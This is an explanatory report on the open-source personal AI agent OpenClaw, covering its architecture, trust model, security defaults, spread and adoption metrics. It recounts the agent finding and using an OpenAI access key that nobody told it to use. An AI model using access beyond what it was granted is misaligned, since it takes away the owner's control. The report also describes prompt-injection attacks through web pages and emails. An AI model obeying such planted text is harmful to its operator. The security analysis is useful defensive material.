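# Open-source personal AI agents: how they spread among early adopters, how they mature, and the security risks of running them at home

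## What a personal AI agent is and how OpenClaw works

A personal AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for one person, with access to that person's files, accounts and messages. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a calendar or send an email by itself, so the agent program gives it the tools to do so. If the program is open source, anyone can download it for free, read and change its code, and run it on a laptop, a small desktop computer or a rented server. Running it on a machine the user controls, rather than using it as a company's online service, is called self-hosting.

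OpenClaw is the largest of these programs. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it, under another name, in November 2025, and a non-profit foundation now develops it in the open. Users reach it through chat apps they already have. Its developers pitch it as a helper for inboxes, calendars, coding and recurring chores.

A personal AI agent carries out tasks, while a chatbot produces an answer and leaves the person to act on it. Deni Ellis Béchard, who tried OpenClaw early in 2026 for a Scientific American article of the same name, forwarded some voice memos to his agent to be transcribed. The agent downloaded transcription software from GitHub, the site where programmers share code, then installed it, ran it and saved the text to his desktop. Later he told it to set up whatever it needed to telephone him, and it called as he was finishing the article. Older assistants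 such as Siri and Alexa also act, but only on a fixed set of commands.

Béchard had picked Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic that people could already use in a browser. The agent could do more than Claude in a browser because of its harness, the software that gives a language model tools, memory and instructions and carries out the actions the model selects.

AI labs also sell agents. With a hosted agent, the lab runs the harness on its own servers, decides which tools the model gets, and can change or withdraw any of them for every customer at once. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on the customer's own computer instead, but Anthropic still writes it. One company is therefore responsible for both the model and the harness, whereas nobody is responsible for both with OpenClaw.

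### Who supplies what

A deployment channel is the route by which a language model reaches the place where it acts, including whoever supplies each part. One company supplies most of the parts for a hosted agent, while OpenClaw's parts come from people who may never have dealt with each other.

The model comes from a lab or from a project that publishes open weights, which anyone can download and run. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Xi'an Jiaotong University, lists GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qianwen among the models that work with the same harness, so the choice can depend on cost or availability. Volunteers write much of the harness. Many of the skills, which are add-ons made chiefly of written instructions, come from strangers who share them through a public registry, ClawHub. The operator, who installs and configures the agent and whose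 authority it acts with, supplies the machine, the passwords and access keys, and the permissions.

Each supplier controls one part and sees little of the others. A lab can train its model to refuse certain requests and can close a customer's account, but it cannot control which folders the operator lets the agent access. If the operator runs an open-weight model at home, the lab has no account to close. The maintainers of the harness choose its default settings but cannot make anyone install an update. Only the operator is in a position to check whether the parts are safe together, and someone who set up the agent for help with email may not know how to do that.

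### The parts in order

Wang and colleagues divide OpenClaw into seven components. The order in which a message meets them is easier to follow.

Users message OpenClaw through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage or a web chat page. Their messages go to the gateway, the always-running central process that receives messages, calls the model and runs tools. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each machine has one gateway, which by default accepts connections only from programs on that machine. Phones and other computers can connect to it as "nodes", which give the agent access to features such as a camera, screen recording or the device's location. A new device needs approval before it can join.

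The gateway also controls who can reach the agent. Under the standard settings described in OpenClaw's *Security*, a stranger who writes to the agent on most chat apps receives a pairing code, and the gateway does not pass the message on. The agent responds in a group chat only if the operator has listed that chat, and usually only when someone mentions the agent by name. However, the project's container images, which package the software for servers, listen on a more exposed address by default, and a few workplace chat channels let every member of the workspace message the agent.

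Once a message is accepted, the harness assembles the context, which OpenClaw's *Context* defines as everything OpenClaw sends to the model for a run. The context includes standing rules, the available tools, a list of skills, the conversation so far, any attachments, and the results of earlier actions. The harness has to send all this because the model keeps no memory between calls.

The harness then calls the model, which returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as reading a file, opening a web page, sending a message, or running a shell command. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, and it can do nearly anything the logged-in user could do. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the harness checks that the request has the right form before carrying it out. It then adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating the process until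 the model gives a final answer. Within one conversation, the gateway handles these runs one at a time so that they don't overwrite each other's records.

What lasts between conversations lies in files. The default instructions in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* put it to the model directly: "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity." They are ordinary text files in a folder that the project calls the workspace, and the operator can open and edit them. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* gives the main ones:

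| File | What it holds | When the model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use memory | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| USER.md | The operator's preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | The main private session only |
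| Daily notes | A log for each date | Today's and yesterday's at the start of a session, as a recommendation |

Wang and colleagues write that long-term memory in such agents is often a vector database, which a program searches by similarity of meaning. OpenClaw keeps a searchable index, but it stores the memory itself in these files. The files, the agent's description of itself, and its installed skills make up its persistent state, and a sentence that gets into that state can shape what the agent does weeks later.

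OpenClaw stores passwords, access keys and transcripts outside the workspace, but this separation gives little protection. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) points out that the agent inherits the privileges of the user account that installed it. Unless the operator turns on sandboxing, the agent can open any file that account can open, including the keys OpenClaw stores.

A skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md. Wang and colleagues distinguish three parts of a skill: a description, which helps the model find the right skill for a task, instructions, and supporting material such as scripts and templates. The instructions are in ordinary language, so installing a skill means adding text that the model will treat as guidance, and sometimes code that it will run. If two skills share a name, the one in the workspace takes precedence over the one that came with the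 software.

Finally, the agent can start work without being sent a message. OpenClaw's *Automation* describes a built-in scheduler for reminders and recurring jobs, such as a report at nine each morning or an inbox check every half hour. An operator can add "standing orders", permanent instructions that the harness includes in every session. A scheduled job can use the same kinds of tools as a conversation, and it may run while the operator is asleep.

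### One request from message to action

An operator might run OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home, link it to WhatsApp, email and an online calendar, and type, "Move my dentist appointment and tell my wife."

The gateway receives the message, identifies the sender and finds the conversation it belongs to. If the operator linked a personal WhatsApp account instead of a separate number, the gateway also receives whatever else people send to that account.

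Next the harness builds the context. It includes USER.md, which has a place for relationships and may contain the wife's name. It also includes MEMORY.md, because this is the operator's private chat. If a commercial provider runs the model, the harness then sends all of that text from the house to the provider's servers. Self-hosting covers the harness and the files, but it covers the model only if the operator runs one on their own machine.

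The context does not yet include the date and time of the appointment, so the model first outputs a tool request to search the calendar for "dentist". A calendar skill may supply the exact command. The gateway runs the command on the Mac mini under the operator's own user account, without pausing for approval. The search returns an entry for Thursday at three with the name of the practice, and the harness calls the model again.

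The practice has to agree to move the appointment, so editing the calendar is not enough. The agent might search the mailbox for the confirmation email, find a link for changing the booking and open it in a browser. At this point it is reading text that someone outside the household wrote. It can also fill in and submit the form, using whatever logins the browser holds. The operator never named a new day, so the agent can either ask the operator or choose a free slot that fits the calendar. If it chooses one itself, the default settings for shell commands will not pause it for confirmation.

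Once the new time is booked, the agent updates the calendar entry. For the second half of the request, it finds the wife's contact details, drafts a short message and calls the messaging tool. By default, an agent with that tool can write to other conversations and through other apps, so a request that came in on WhatsApp can lead it to send an iMessage to someone else. If the message goes out from the operator's account, it carries the operator's name. In OpenClaw's security programme, the maintainers warn that agents can send messages as their owner and damage relationships.

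The agent then reports back, and the harness saves the transcript. If the tools finish but the model hasn't written an answer, the harness can call the model once more, without tools, for a closing reply. If a tool failed and no retry succeeded, the harness tells the model in that call to report the failure. The model may also write the new date into the day's notes, where the next session can read it.

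The agent did all of this in response to an eight-word message. Whether that is reasonable depends on who can message the agent, which the project's developers address in writing.

### The trust model

Software assumes that everyone inside its trust boundary is trustworthy. According to its *Security trust model*, OpenClaw supports only one trust boundary per gateway, around either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent that has tools shares the authority the operator gave it.

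If a husband runs the agent and lets his wife write to it, she can ask for anything the agent can do, including a search through his mail. By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can also read the transcripts of all other agents on the same gateway, even those that belong to different people. The project offers settings that narrow this access, and roles for teammates, but the maintainers describe the roles as guardrails for collaboration. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, ideally under separate user accounts or on separate machines.

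IMDA raises the same problem for offices. Once an operator connects OpenClaw to a shared Slack channel, it may take instructions from anyone in the channel without further authentication.

OpenClaw's default for shell commands follows from this model. In late November 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* still listed the default for commands on the gateway's own machine and on paired devices as "full" with prompts "off", which means the agent may run any command without confirmation. The project calls this "YOLO mode", after "you only live once". The April 2026 edition of *Exec approvals* introduced it as "now the default host behavior", which suggests that the default was once different. An operator can instead let only listed commands run without a prompt, and the "cautious" preset sets this up in one step.

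The maintainers call the open default "intentional UX" (user experience) and deny that it is a vulnerability by itself. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's security policy ties the default to a "one-user trusted-operator model". If only the machine's owner gives orders, the owner could have typed the same command by hand, so a prompt guards mainly against accidents. The default also keeps the agent useful, since an agent that stops for permission at every command cannot do much overnight. OpenClaw's vision document gives the aim as "strong defaults without killing capability".

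This argument holds up reasonably well as applied to people. Plenty of ordinary software runs with its owner's full authority, and the maintainers are probably right that most failures are mundane cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". But the model can also take instructions from anything else in its context, which in the dentist example includes an email from outside the house.

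### Prompt injection and sandboxing

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from its operator. The attacker does not need to be able to message the agent. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that, while summarising a web page, reads hidden text telling it to disclose what else is in its context. Emails, documents and tool output can also carry such text. The attack works because the model receives the operator's request and the attacker's text together and can mistake one for the other.

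OpenClaw's maintainers advise operators to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and only then to think about the model. They assume that someone can manipulate the model, so the damage it can do should be kept small. Leaving shell commands unrestricted by default conflicts with that aim, because a manipulated model can then do a great deal of damage. The maintainers also don't treat prompt injection alone as a flaw in the project's code, and they close reports of it unless the attack also gets around a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. This is consistent with the project's trust model, and it leaves operators largely responsible for limiting the damage.

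The main tool for that job is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in one, but the operator has to switch it on. Inside a well-configured sandbox, an agent tricked by a hostile email could not read the tax returns elsewhere on the disk. It could still misuse the calendar, the mailbox and the message thread with the operator's wife, because it needs access to all three to move the appointment.

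## How the software spread and who installs it

The first person to run OpenClaw was its creator, Peter Steinberger, who had spent 13 years building a company around PDF software (Roytburg, 2026, *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*). In an early 2026 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for OpenClaw*), Steinberger says he had wanted an AI personal assistant since the previous April but put the idea aside because he expected the big AI labs to build one. By November none had, so he connected WhatsApp to Claude Code himself. The first version, which took about an hour to build, passed each incoming message to Claude Code and sent the answer back to his phone.

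Steinberger spent a few more hours adding support for images, then took the agent on a trip to Marrakesh. There he absent-mindedly sent it a voice message, which he had never programmed it to handle, and it replied. When he asked how, the agent explained that it had inspected the file to identify the format, converted it, found an OpenAI access key on his machine and used the key to get a transcript. Nobody had told it to use the key. Steinberger says that was when he himself became convinced.

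The project changed its name four times in under ten weeks. The programmer Simon Willison traced the names through the project's Git history, the log of every change to its files.

| In use from | Name | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Warelay | Short for "WhatsApp relay" |
| 3 December 2025 | CLAWDIS | A lobster's claw and the TARDIS, the time machine in *Doctor Who* |
| 2 January 2026 | Clawdbot | A pun on Claude, with a web address Steinberger liked |
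| 27 January 2026 | Moltbot | Chosen after Anthropic objected to the resemblance to Claude |
| 30 January 2026 | OpenClaw | Chosen because Steinberger disliked "Moltbot" |

During the change to Moltbot, Steinberger tried to swap the names of two Twitter accounts, and someone took the old name in the five seconds between his clicks. The new holder used it to promote cryptocurrency tokens and distribute malware. Others did much the same on GitHub and on npm, the registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. Steinberger planned the next name change in secret, with decoy names, but someone still copied the project's website to spread malware. Anthropic would not let him redirect visitors from the old addresses, and he worried that people searching for the old names would end up on malicious sites.

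### The surge of January 2026

A contributor who goes by Shadow had sent Steinberger code to connect the agent to Discord, a chat service popular with programmers and gamers. Around 1 January, Steinberger put his own agent in a public Discord server. It had no sandbox, only an instruction to listen to nobody but him. Visitors tried to hack it or watched him use it to develop its own software. He says this was when other people understood what it was for, and the first promotional videos followed.

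The wider surge came in late January. In MacStories' *OpenClaw Showed Me What the Future of Personal AI Assistants Looks Like*, Federico Viticci, who writes about Apple devices, described an assistant that ran his lights, speakers, notes and Gmail and talked to him over Telegram. The journalist Casey Newton writes in Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot* that he read the article and installed the software that weekend. KuzeyAbi (2026) posted the project to Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, on 26 January. The thread, *Clawdbot*, received 405 points and 261 comments. By the end of that week, the project's website had drawn two million visitors in seven days, according to OpenClaw's renaming announcement.

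Much of the software's spread was by word of mouth. Béchard, whose Scientific American experiments were mentioned earlier, heard about it from a friend. The project's rapid growth also attracted people like Corbridge. In *Update #37*, he traces his interest to a friend's post with a chart of the project's GitHub stars, which users of the site give to bookmark projects they like. He reasoned that anything growing so fast was worth a look, and watched several YouTube videos published only hours before.

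The Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer, became the machine most associated with the hobby. An agent that works overnight needs a computer that stays on, and using a separate one keeps the agent away from the owner's main files. Newton reports that creators on X and YouTube said they had bought Mac minis for this purpose, and that Best Buy had sold out of them in San Francisco by the end of his first weekend. The project's FAQ already addressed whether users had to buy a Mac mini, and the answer was no. Codingfield's *A Week with OpenClaw* (2026) describes installing the software on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a hobbyist's single-board computer, which its owner found more powerful than necessary. ClawdBytes' *OpenClaw the complete guide* (2026) still recommended a $600 Mac mini in April, though it acknowledged that the machine had become a meme.

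On 28 January, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment and people can only read. Fintech Brainfood counted 2,129 agents after 48 hours, and the site claimed 1.5 million after 72 hours. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz later found that about 17,000 people controlled all of these agents. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

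The Hacker News thread and the run on Mac minis came before Moltbook, so Moltbook could not have started the surge, but it made the software news outside the technology press. Screenshots of agents apparently plotting against humans circulated widely, and strangers wrote to Steinberger in capital letters to demand that he shut the site down. He called it "the finest slop", and he and his interviewer both suspected that people had prompted the most dramatic posts. Moltbook also gave owners something to do with their agents. If it brought in many more people than the 17,000 Wiz identified, it did so through publicity.

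### What drove it

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to the software's spread. Most of the evidence is what Steinberger and early users said about their own choices. Their accounts are good evidence of what they liked, but may not explain why hundreds of thousands of others paid attention.

People could install the software without buying anything or getting approval, which helped it spread. The licence even permits resale, and people ran the software on whatever machines they had. One commenter on Hacker News had put it on a virtual machine on a home server within days of hearing about it. However, the model usually costs money. Another commenter had spent more than $300 in two days on what seemed like basic tasks. Viticci used 180 million tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill. *OpenClaw (aka Clawdbot) and the AI Threshold Effect*, a Leonis Newsletter article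 by three writers connected with an investment firm, estimates that email, calendar and light research on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, cost roughly $400 a month, and that a disciplined user could get by on about $70. The software being free explains how quickly people could start, but not why they were willing to pay such bills.

Part of the software's appeal is that people can message it from a chat app. In Marrakesh, where the internet connection was poor but WhatsApp still worked, Steinberger constantly used the agent to translate things and find places to eat. Newton says he was drawn to the agent because he could message it from his phone, it had a memory, and it ran on his own computer. Willison says the two big selling points of this kind of software are control from a phone and scheduled tasks. Anthropic added recurring tasks to Cowork, its agent for office work,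 on the day he wrote that, so at least one competitor saw demand for scheduled tasks.

The best-documented reason people first installed the software is that they saw other users demonstrate it, which is how Newton, Corbridge and Béchard all describe being drawn in. Shared code then made the software useful to more people. Weidener and colleagues report that ClawHub held at least 5,705 skills by early February, and that within about ten weeks the software had grown from a relay for one chat app into a program that worked with 15 or more, as well as with web browsers and smart-home devices. They credit community-contributed skills for this growth, though some of it came from changes to the program itself, such as Shadow's Discord code. The demonstrations were also flattering, since a small group of expert users produces most of the polished examples, as the Leonis writers point out. They add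 that many people who star a project never run it.

OpenClaw is unusual in that its agent can help users change the software. Steinberger gave the agent information about its own source code, its documentation and the model it was running on, so a user who disliked something could ask for a change and the agent would edit its own code. Viticci's agent added features to itself. Steinberger says that many people who had never written software sent him proposed code changes, which he calls "prompt requests", partly as a joke about their quality. He also met the owner of a design agency who was running 25 small web services without knowing how they worked. The agent's help explains how people without training became contributors, but it explains less well how they got started. For a long time, users could install the program only by downloading the source code and building it with typed commands,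 and the agent could not help with that because it was not yet running.

One explanation for OpenClaw's spread is that the models improved. Leonis argues that Claude Opus 4.5 could plan, use several tools in a row and recover from errors, where earlier models got stuck. It compares OpenClaw with AutoGPT, an open-source agent that went viral in 2023 after the release of GPT-4. AutoGPT's users had to supervise loops that made no progress while their bills grew, and most stopped using it within months. On this view, the idea was already familiar in 2023 and lacked only a capable enough model.

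Some evidence supports this explanation. Steinberger's voice message is an example of the kind of recovery described above. Leonis also found that cheaper models often broke down on complex tasks in OpenClaw, so the model mattered even when the harness stayed the same. Anthropic built Cowork after noticing that people were using Claude Code for jobs such as sorting folders, which suggests that the new abilities created demand well beyond OpenClaw. This evidence shows that good models made the software work better, but not that they made it spread. Other developers had access to the same models and did not produce a craze. Steinberger's explanation is that his competitors "take themselves too serious", while he wanted his project to be fun and weird. This is also a guess, and he is obviously fond of the project.

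### China

In China, users could replace the American model and chat app with local ones. The release of 30 January supported Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a model from the phone maker Xiaomi. Chinese developers adapted the software to DeepSeek's models and to domestic messaging apps. By mid-March, Tencent and the AI company Z.ai had announced services based on the software. Local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres had also announced measures to build an industry around it, while national authorities restricted its use in state bodies. Investors looked for companies that might profit, in what was called the "lobster trade" after the project's mascot.

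Price probably helped as well. Leonis put Kimi and MiniMax, another Chinese model, at 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of Claude Opus 4.5, but found both much less reliable on complicated jobs. The companies' announcements are well documented and show what firms expected people to want, but not how many households in China ran an agent.

### Rivals and derivatives

Other programmers soon wrote their own versions. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 30 similar projects. OpenClaw is written mainly in TypeScript, and 22 of the 30 use neither TypeScript nor the closely related JavaScript, so most of these developers wrote new programs instead of modifying a copy. The list is a selection, ordered by programming language, and does not show which projects descend from OpenClaw and which only resemble it.

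| Project | Language | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| NanoClaw | TypeScript | A simpler assistant that runs in containers |
| ZeroClaw | Rust | Low-overhead infrastructure with a replaceable core |
| IronClaw | Rust | Privacy, with encrypted local data |
| nanobot | Python | A lightweight research assistant that installs in one click |
| PicoClaw | Go | Old phones and other limited hardware |
| MimiClaw | C | An always-on assistant on a low-power microcontroller |

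Several of these projects, including NanoClaw and IronClaw, compete on isolation and security, while others compete on size. Raspberry Pi, which makes cheap single-board computers popular with hobbyists, suggests PicoClaw for its smallest boards and OpenClaw for larger ones. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is another rival but is not on the list.

### Who the adopters are

Viticci called the software "a nerdy project, a tinkerer's laboratory" and did not expect it to overtake ordinary chatbots soon. Gruber (2026), a blogger who quoted Viticci's article on 26 January, agreed that interest was soaring but thought all the excitement came from "people who already understand it". That was probably true of most of the people excited about it at the time.

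The most systematic evidence comes from *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework* (Du, 2026), a survey of 436 people who had used OpenClaw. Du recruited them through an online survey platform and communities interested in AI tools. About 63 per cent were men and 53 per cent were between 18 and 29. Students made up 42.2 per cent, academics and researchers 21.1 per cent, and industry professionals the rest. Most (59.2 per cent) had a postgraduate degree.

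Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Du then fitted a model in which beliefs about the software shape feelings about it, and those feelings shape the intention to keep using it. Each coefficient is the change in one measure, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation and the other factors in that part of the model stay fixed. The coefficient on intention was 0.49 for a favourable attitude and −0.22 for distrust. The belief that OpenClaw was better than the alternatives contributed most to a favourable attitude (0.32), followed by its apparent intelligence (0.27) and its personalisation (0.21). Perceived risk contributed most to distrust (0.28). The average score was 3.18 for perceived risk, close to the midpoint, and 3.90 for intention to continue.

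Du's respondents saw some risk, and most planned to keep using the software. This fits the idea that usefulness outweighed worry, but Du surveyed only people who had already tried the software, so the sample excluded anyone the risks had put off altogether. Du also took the direction of the effects from theory. People who enjoy using an agent may come to think it less risky, and a survey taken at a single point in time could not detect that. Recruiting through AI communities would favour students and researchers whatever the wider population looked like. The questionnaire did not measure technical skill, so it cannot show how many respondents could have secured what they had installed.

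Individual accounts give more detail about the skill involved. Newton installed the software with one command and within about ten minutes had connected his email, his calendar and several note-taking and task apps. He called this the high point of his time with it. He spent the week trying to get the agent to produce a personalised morning briefing, and he uninstalled it because of the ways it broke. In *Who is OpenClaw for?*, another early installer, uzyn, had no complaint about the technology but could not say who needed it.

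Six months later, Ahmed (2026) tried OpenClaw for Tom's Hardware on a mini PC that also ran the model, and described the test in *Setting up OpenClaw isn’t as straightforward*. According to AInauten's digest of the article, getting everything to work took considerably more effort than online reports had suggested, and the agent completed only some of its tasks. This is compatible with Newton's experience, because Newton pasted in access keys for three commercial providers, while Ahmed also had to choose a model and run it on modest hardware. Connecting an agent to one's accounts had become easier than the rest of the setup, but that connection also exposes the accounts.

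### The maintainer's warning and the loss of the barrier

At the end of January, Shadow, by then a leading maintainer, warned on Discord that if you can't understand how to run a command line, OpenClaw is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". Heim (2026) reported the warning for TechCrunch on 30 January in *OpenClaw’s AI assistants are now building their own social network*, and IBTimes UK repeated it for general readers in *AI Agents Are Autonomously Building Their Own Social Network*.

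The warning used the command line as a rough test of competence. Someone who can type instructions to an operating system probably has some idea of what an agent could do with the same power. The test was never strict, since Newton's installation needed only a single pasted command, and it was already failing. Steinberger told his interviewer that newcomers to the project's Discord server were asking what a terminal was (the window where users type commands). He told them that if they had to ask, they shouldn't use the software, but they installed it anyway.

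Teachers and companies then addressed those newcomers. Six days after Heim's report, freeCodeCamp, a free site for people learning to program, published *OpenClaw Full Tutorial for Beginners* (Carnes, 2026). In mid-February the founder of AI.com, which had advertised during the Super Bowl, promised a version of OpenClaw that people could use "without any technical skills", but Willison (2026) found that visitors to the site could only reserve a username. Working products followed, and by April ClawdBytes was calling hosted versions such as StartClaw and MyClaw the easiest way to begin.

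Hardware companies also saw a market. The processor maker AMD announced a category of "Agent Computer" whose main user is an AI agent, as Pirzada (2026) explained in March in *Run OpenClaw Locally On AMD Ryzen™ AI Max+ Processors and Radeon™ GPUs*. The manufacturer Beelink sold mini PCs with OpenClaw already installed, according to Productivity Quest's *Installing OpenClaw on a $329 Windows Mini PC*. HP published Smith's *What is OpenClaw?*, a setup guide for owners of its gaming PCs, and Corsair's *How to use OpenClaw* called installation "surprisingly straightforward". All these companies had something to sell, so their guides are poor evidence that setup was easy, but better evidence that the companies hoped to reach gamers and home users, a very different group from Shadow's tinkerers.

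The project moved in the same direction. Hale's *OpenClaw reveals iOS and Android mobile apps at last* (2026) reports that it released phone apps at the end of June, to poor first reviews. Simpler installation was one of the aims of version 2.0, released at the end of August, according to TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026). ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Improves User Onboarding* (2026), a summary of the project's announcement of 4 September, describes a Mac app that installs everything without a terminal and looks for AI accounts the user already has. A Windows installer had come out in June.

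The command line no longer keeps people without technical knowledge from running an agent, though none of this evidence establishes how many now do. The security precautions have not become simpler to the same degree. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent*, which gives instructions for home users, strongly recommends an isolated system or virtual machine, separate accounts for the agent, and a control page that nobody can reach from the public internet without logging in. A person who has just clicked through an installer may not know how to set up any of these.

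## What stars, contributors and users show about maturity

An installer that needs no terminal shows which people the developers hope to reach, but not whether those people use the software. Researchers and journalists have tried to find out from counts of GitHub stars, code contributors, downloads and users, but these counts often disagree. "Mature" also has two meanings here. Adoption is mature when most of the people who will ever use a product already use it. Software is mature when it works dependably, updates rarely break it, and somebody takes responsibility for repairs. The two don't always occur together, since a craze can begin and end while the software is still unreliable, and a dependable program can have very few users.

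### Adoption curves

The sociologist Everett Rogers made the S-shaped adoption curve famous in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). The number of adopters grows slowly at first, then quickly as people copy each other, and levels off when few potential adopters remain. A common formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

N(t) is the number of people who have adopted by time t, K is the number who ever will, and r sets the steepness of the curve. The midpoint, m, is the time when half of K have adopted and growth is fastest.

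Rogers called the first 2.5 per cent of adopters innovators, the next 13.5 per cent early adopters, the next 34 per cent the early majority, the next 34 per cent the late majority and the last 16 per cent laggards. These are shares of everyone who eventually adopts, so placing a product on the curve requires guessing that total, K. For example, three million OpenClaw users would all be innovators if 300 million people eventually adopted it, but adoption would already be 75 per cent complete if only four million did.

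Geoffrey Moore, a consultant to technology companies, argued in *Crossing the Chasm* (1991) that many products never spread from early adopters to the majority. Enthusiasts will buy something unfinished and complete it themselves, but ordinary buyers want a product that already works and comes with support, and they look for recommendations from people like themselves.

Rogers's curve predicts that OpenClaw's adoption will rise steeply and then gradually slow, with newcomers who have less and less technical skill. Moore's account predicts that growth will stall once the tinkerers have what they want, and resume only if the developers finish the product for everybody else. On a growth chart, this stall looks the same as the slowdown at the top of Rogers's S-curve.

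OpenClaw's stars have levelled off. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, report that it passed React, a library for building web pages, on 3 March 2026 to become the most-starred software project on GitHub. They link a second burst that month to China, where traffic had risen 1,436 per cent from the previous month. Newer counts come from GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* and from ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), a machine-written summary of a blog post.

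| Date (2026) | Stars | Average gain per day since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | 196,000 | | Willison |
| 3 March | 250,829 | 3,400 | Li and colleagues |
| 24 March | 335,000 | 4,000 | Li and colleagues |
| 25 April | 360,000 | 800 | Li and colleagues |
| 26 August | 388,000 | 230 | GitHub |
| 2 October | 390,000 | about 50 | ClawBeat |

Most of these counts are rounded, so the last rate is approximate. If the total settles near 390,000, the midpoint of the curve was around 15 February, less than three months after the first commit (a saved change to the code).

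### Stars and the example of AutoGPT

Starring a project takes one click and doesn't require installing it. Stars can also attract more stars. Steinberger put a chart of OpenClaw's star count in the project's description, according to *Star History Monthly Feb 2026* (Adela, 2026), and a similar chart drew Corbridge to the software.

In *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested how much can be learned from stars by studying 15 open-source frameworks for building agents. They used GitHub records up to March 2026, covering 808,042 stars, 86,241 commits and 73,997 pull requests (proposed code changes). They measured awareness by stars, adoption by the number of people who contributed code, and retention by whether early contributors came back. The sample included AutoGPT but not OpenClaw.

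AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, 61 per cent of the total it had three years later. Demonstrations on social media appeared to show it doing research, writing code and planning trips by itself. Growth fell sharply within a few months, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its costly loops were one cause. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, gained about 3,000 stars a month for 41 months. AutoGPT still ended up with more stars, about 182,000 to LangChain's 130,000, so a ranking by stars puts it above LangChain, which kept growing long after AutoGPT had faded.

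(Li and colleagues write that AutoGPT took about six months to reach 100,000 stars. Zhang and colleagues worked from the dated record of each star, which makes their figure the better one.)

Some stars may also be fake. Zhang and colleagues flagged a star as anomalous if it met at least two of three criteria: the account was no more than seven days old, all five of its profile fields were blank, and the project received at least 50 stars in the same hour. They flagged 27.7 per cent of the stars of Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, and 16.8 per cent of AutoGPT's. The researchers stress that they found unusual behaviour but did not prove manipulation.

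For AutoGPT, the flagged share is weak evidence even of that. About 28 per cent of the accounts that starred it had blank profiles, and about 61 per cent of its stars arrived in burst hours. If the two were unrelated, about 17 per cent of stars would meet both conditions by chance, almost exactly the share that the test flagged. The test would also flag stars for OpenClaw. Li and colleagues report an average of 710 stars an hour at its peak, 14 times the threshold, so every star from a blank profile in those hours would count as anomalous, even if it were genuine. Langflow's case looks odder, because most of its flagged stars came from accounts created the same day. It is also the study's main example of a project that took off only in its third year, so it is shaky support for the hope that growth will pick up again after it flattens.

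The retention results are harder to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues tracked everyone who first contributed code within 180 days of a project's creation and measured how many contributed again. Most of the loss came in the first 30 days, and people who had not returned after 90 days rarely did. Fewer than 35 per cent of AutoGPT's early contributors came back within a year. LangChain had a much larger group of 569, almost none of whom worked for the company behind it, and kept about 45 per cent. Two Microsoft projects kept 68 and 69 per cent, but many of their early contributors appeared to be Microsoft staff. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people return when a project has become part of their own work, which was true of LangChain because other software depends on it.

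### Contributor density

Zhang and colleagues compare projects of different fame by contributor density, the number of people who have contributed code per 1,000 stars. AutoGPT had 1,716 contributors and about 182,400 stars, so its density was 9.4. The figure in the study's abstract, "fewer than 9", does not match its data. LangChain had 5,362 contributors and a density of about 41.

Li and colleagues report that OpenClaw had more than 1,800 contributors and 360,000 stars in late April 2026. That is about 5 contributors per 1,000 stars, about half of AutoGPT's ratio and an eighth of LangChain's. On this measure, OpenClaw looks even more like hype than AutoGPT.

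The comparison is not fair, though, because the OpenClaw figure comes from a different source that defines contributors differently. Li and colleagues took it from the project's GitHub page, while Zhang and colleagues counted people who wrote commits or pull requests, and in places specify that the pull requests had to be merged (accepted into the code). The AI Corner, a sponsored newsletter, quotes Steinberger as saying in a talk about eight months into the project that almost 3,000 people had commits in it and more than 18,000 had opened a pull request or an issue (a bug report or suggestion). Density was about 8 using the first number and would be close to 50 using the second. The higher figure is too high for Zhang and colleagues' definition, which excludes people who only opened issues. OpenClaw's density by that definition therefore lies somewhere between the two, a range that includes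 both AutoGPT and LangChain.

Contributor density also changes with age. In mid-February, Willison counted 600 contributors, or about 3 per 1,000 stars. Density rose from 3 to 5 to 8 because contributors kept arriving after the rush of stars had ended. LangChain had been gaining contributors for more than three years when Zhang and colleagues measured it, while OpenClaw had been gaining them for five months by April.

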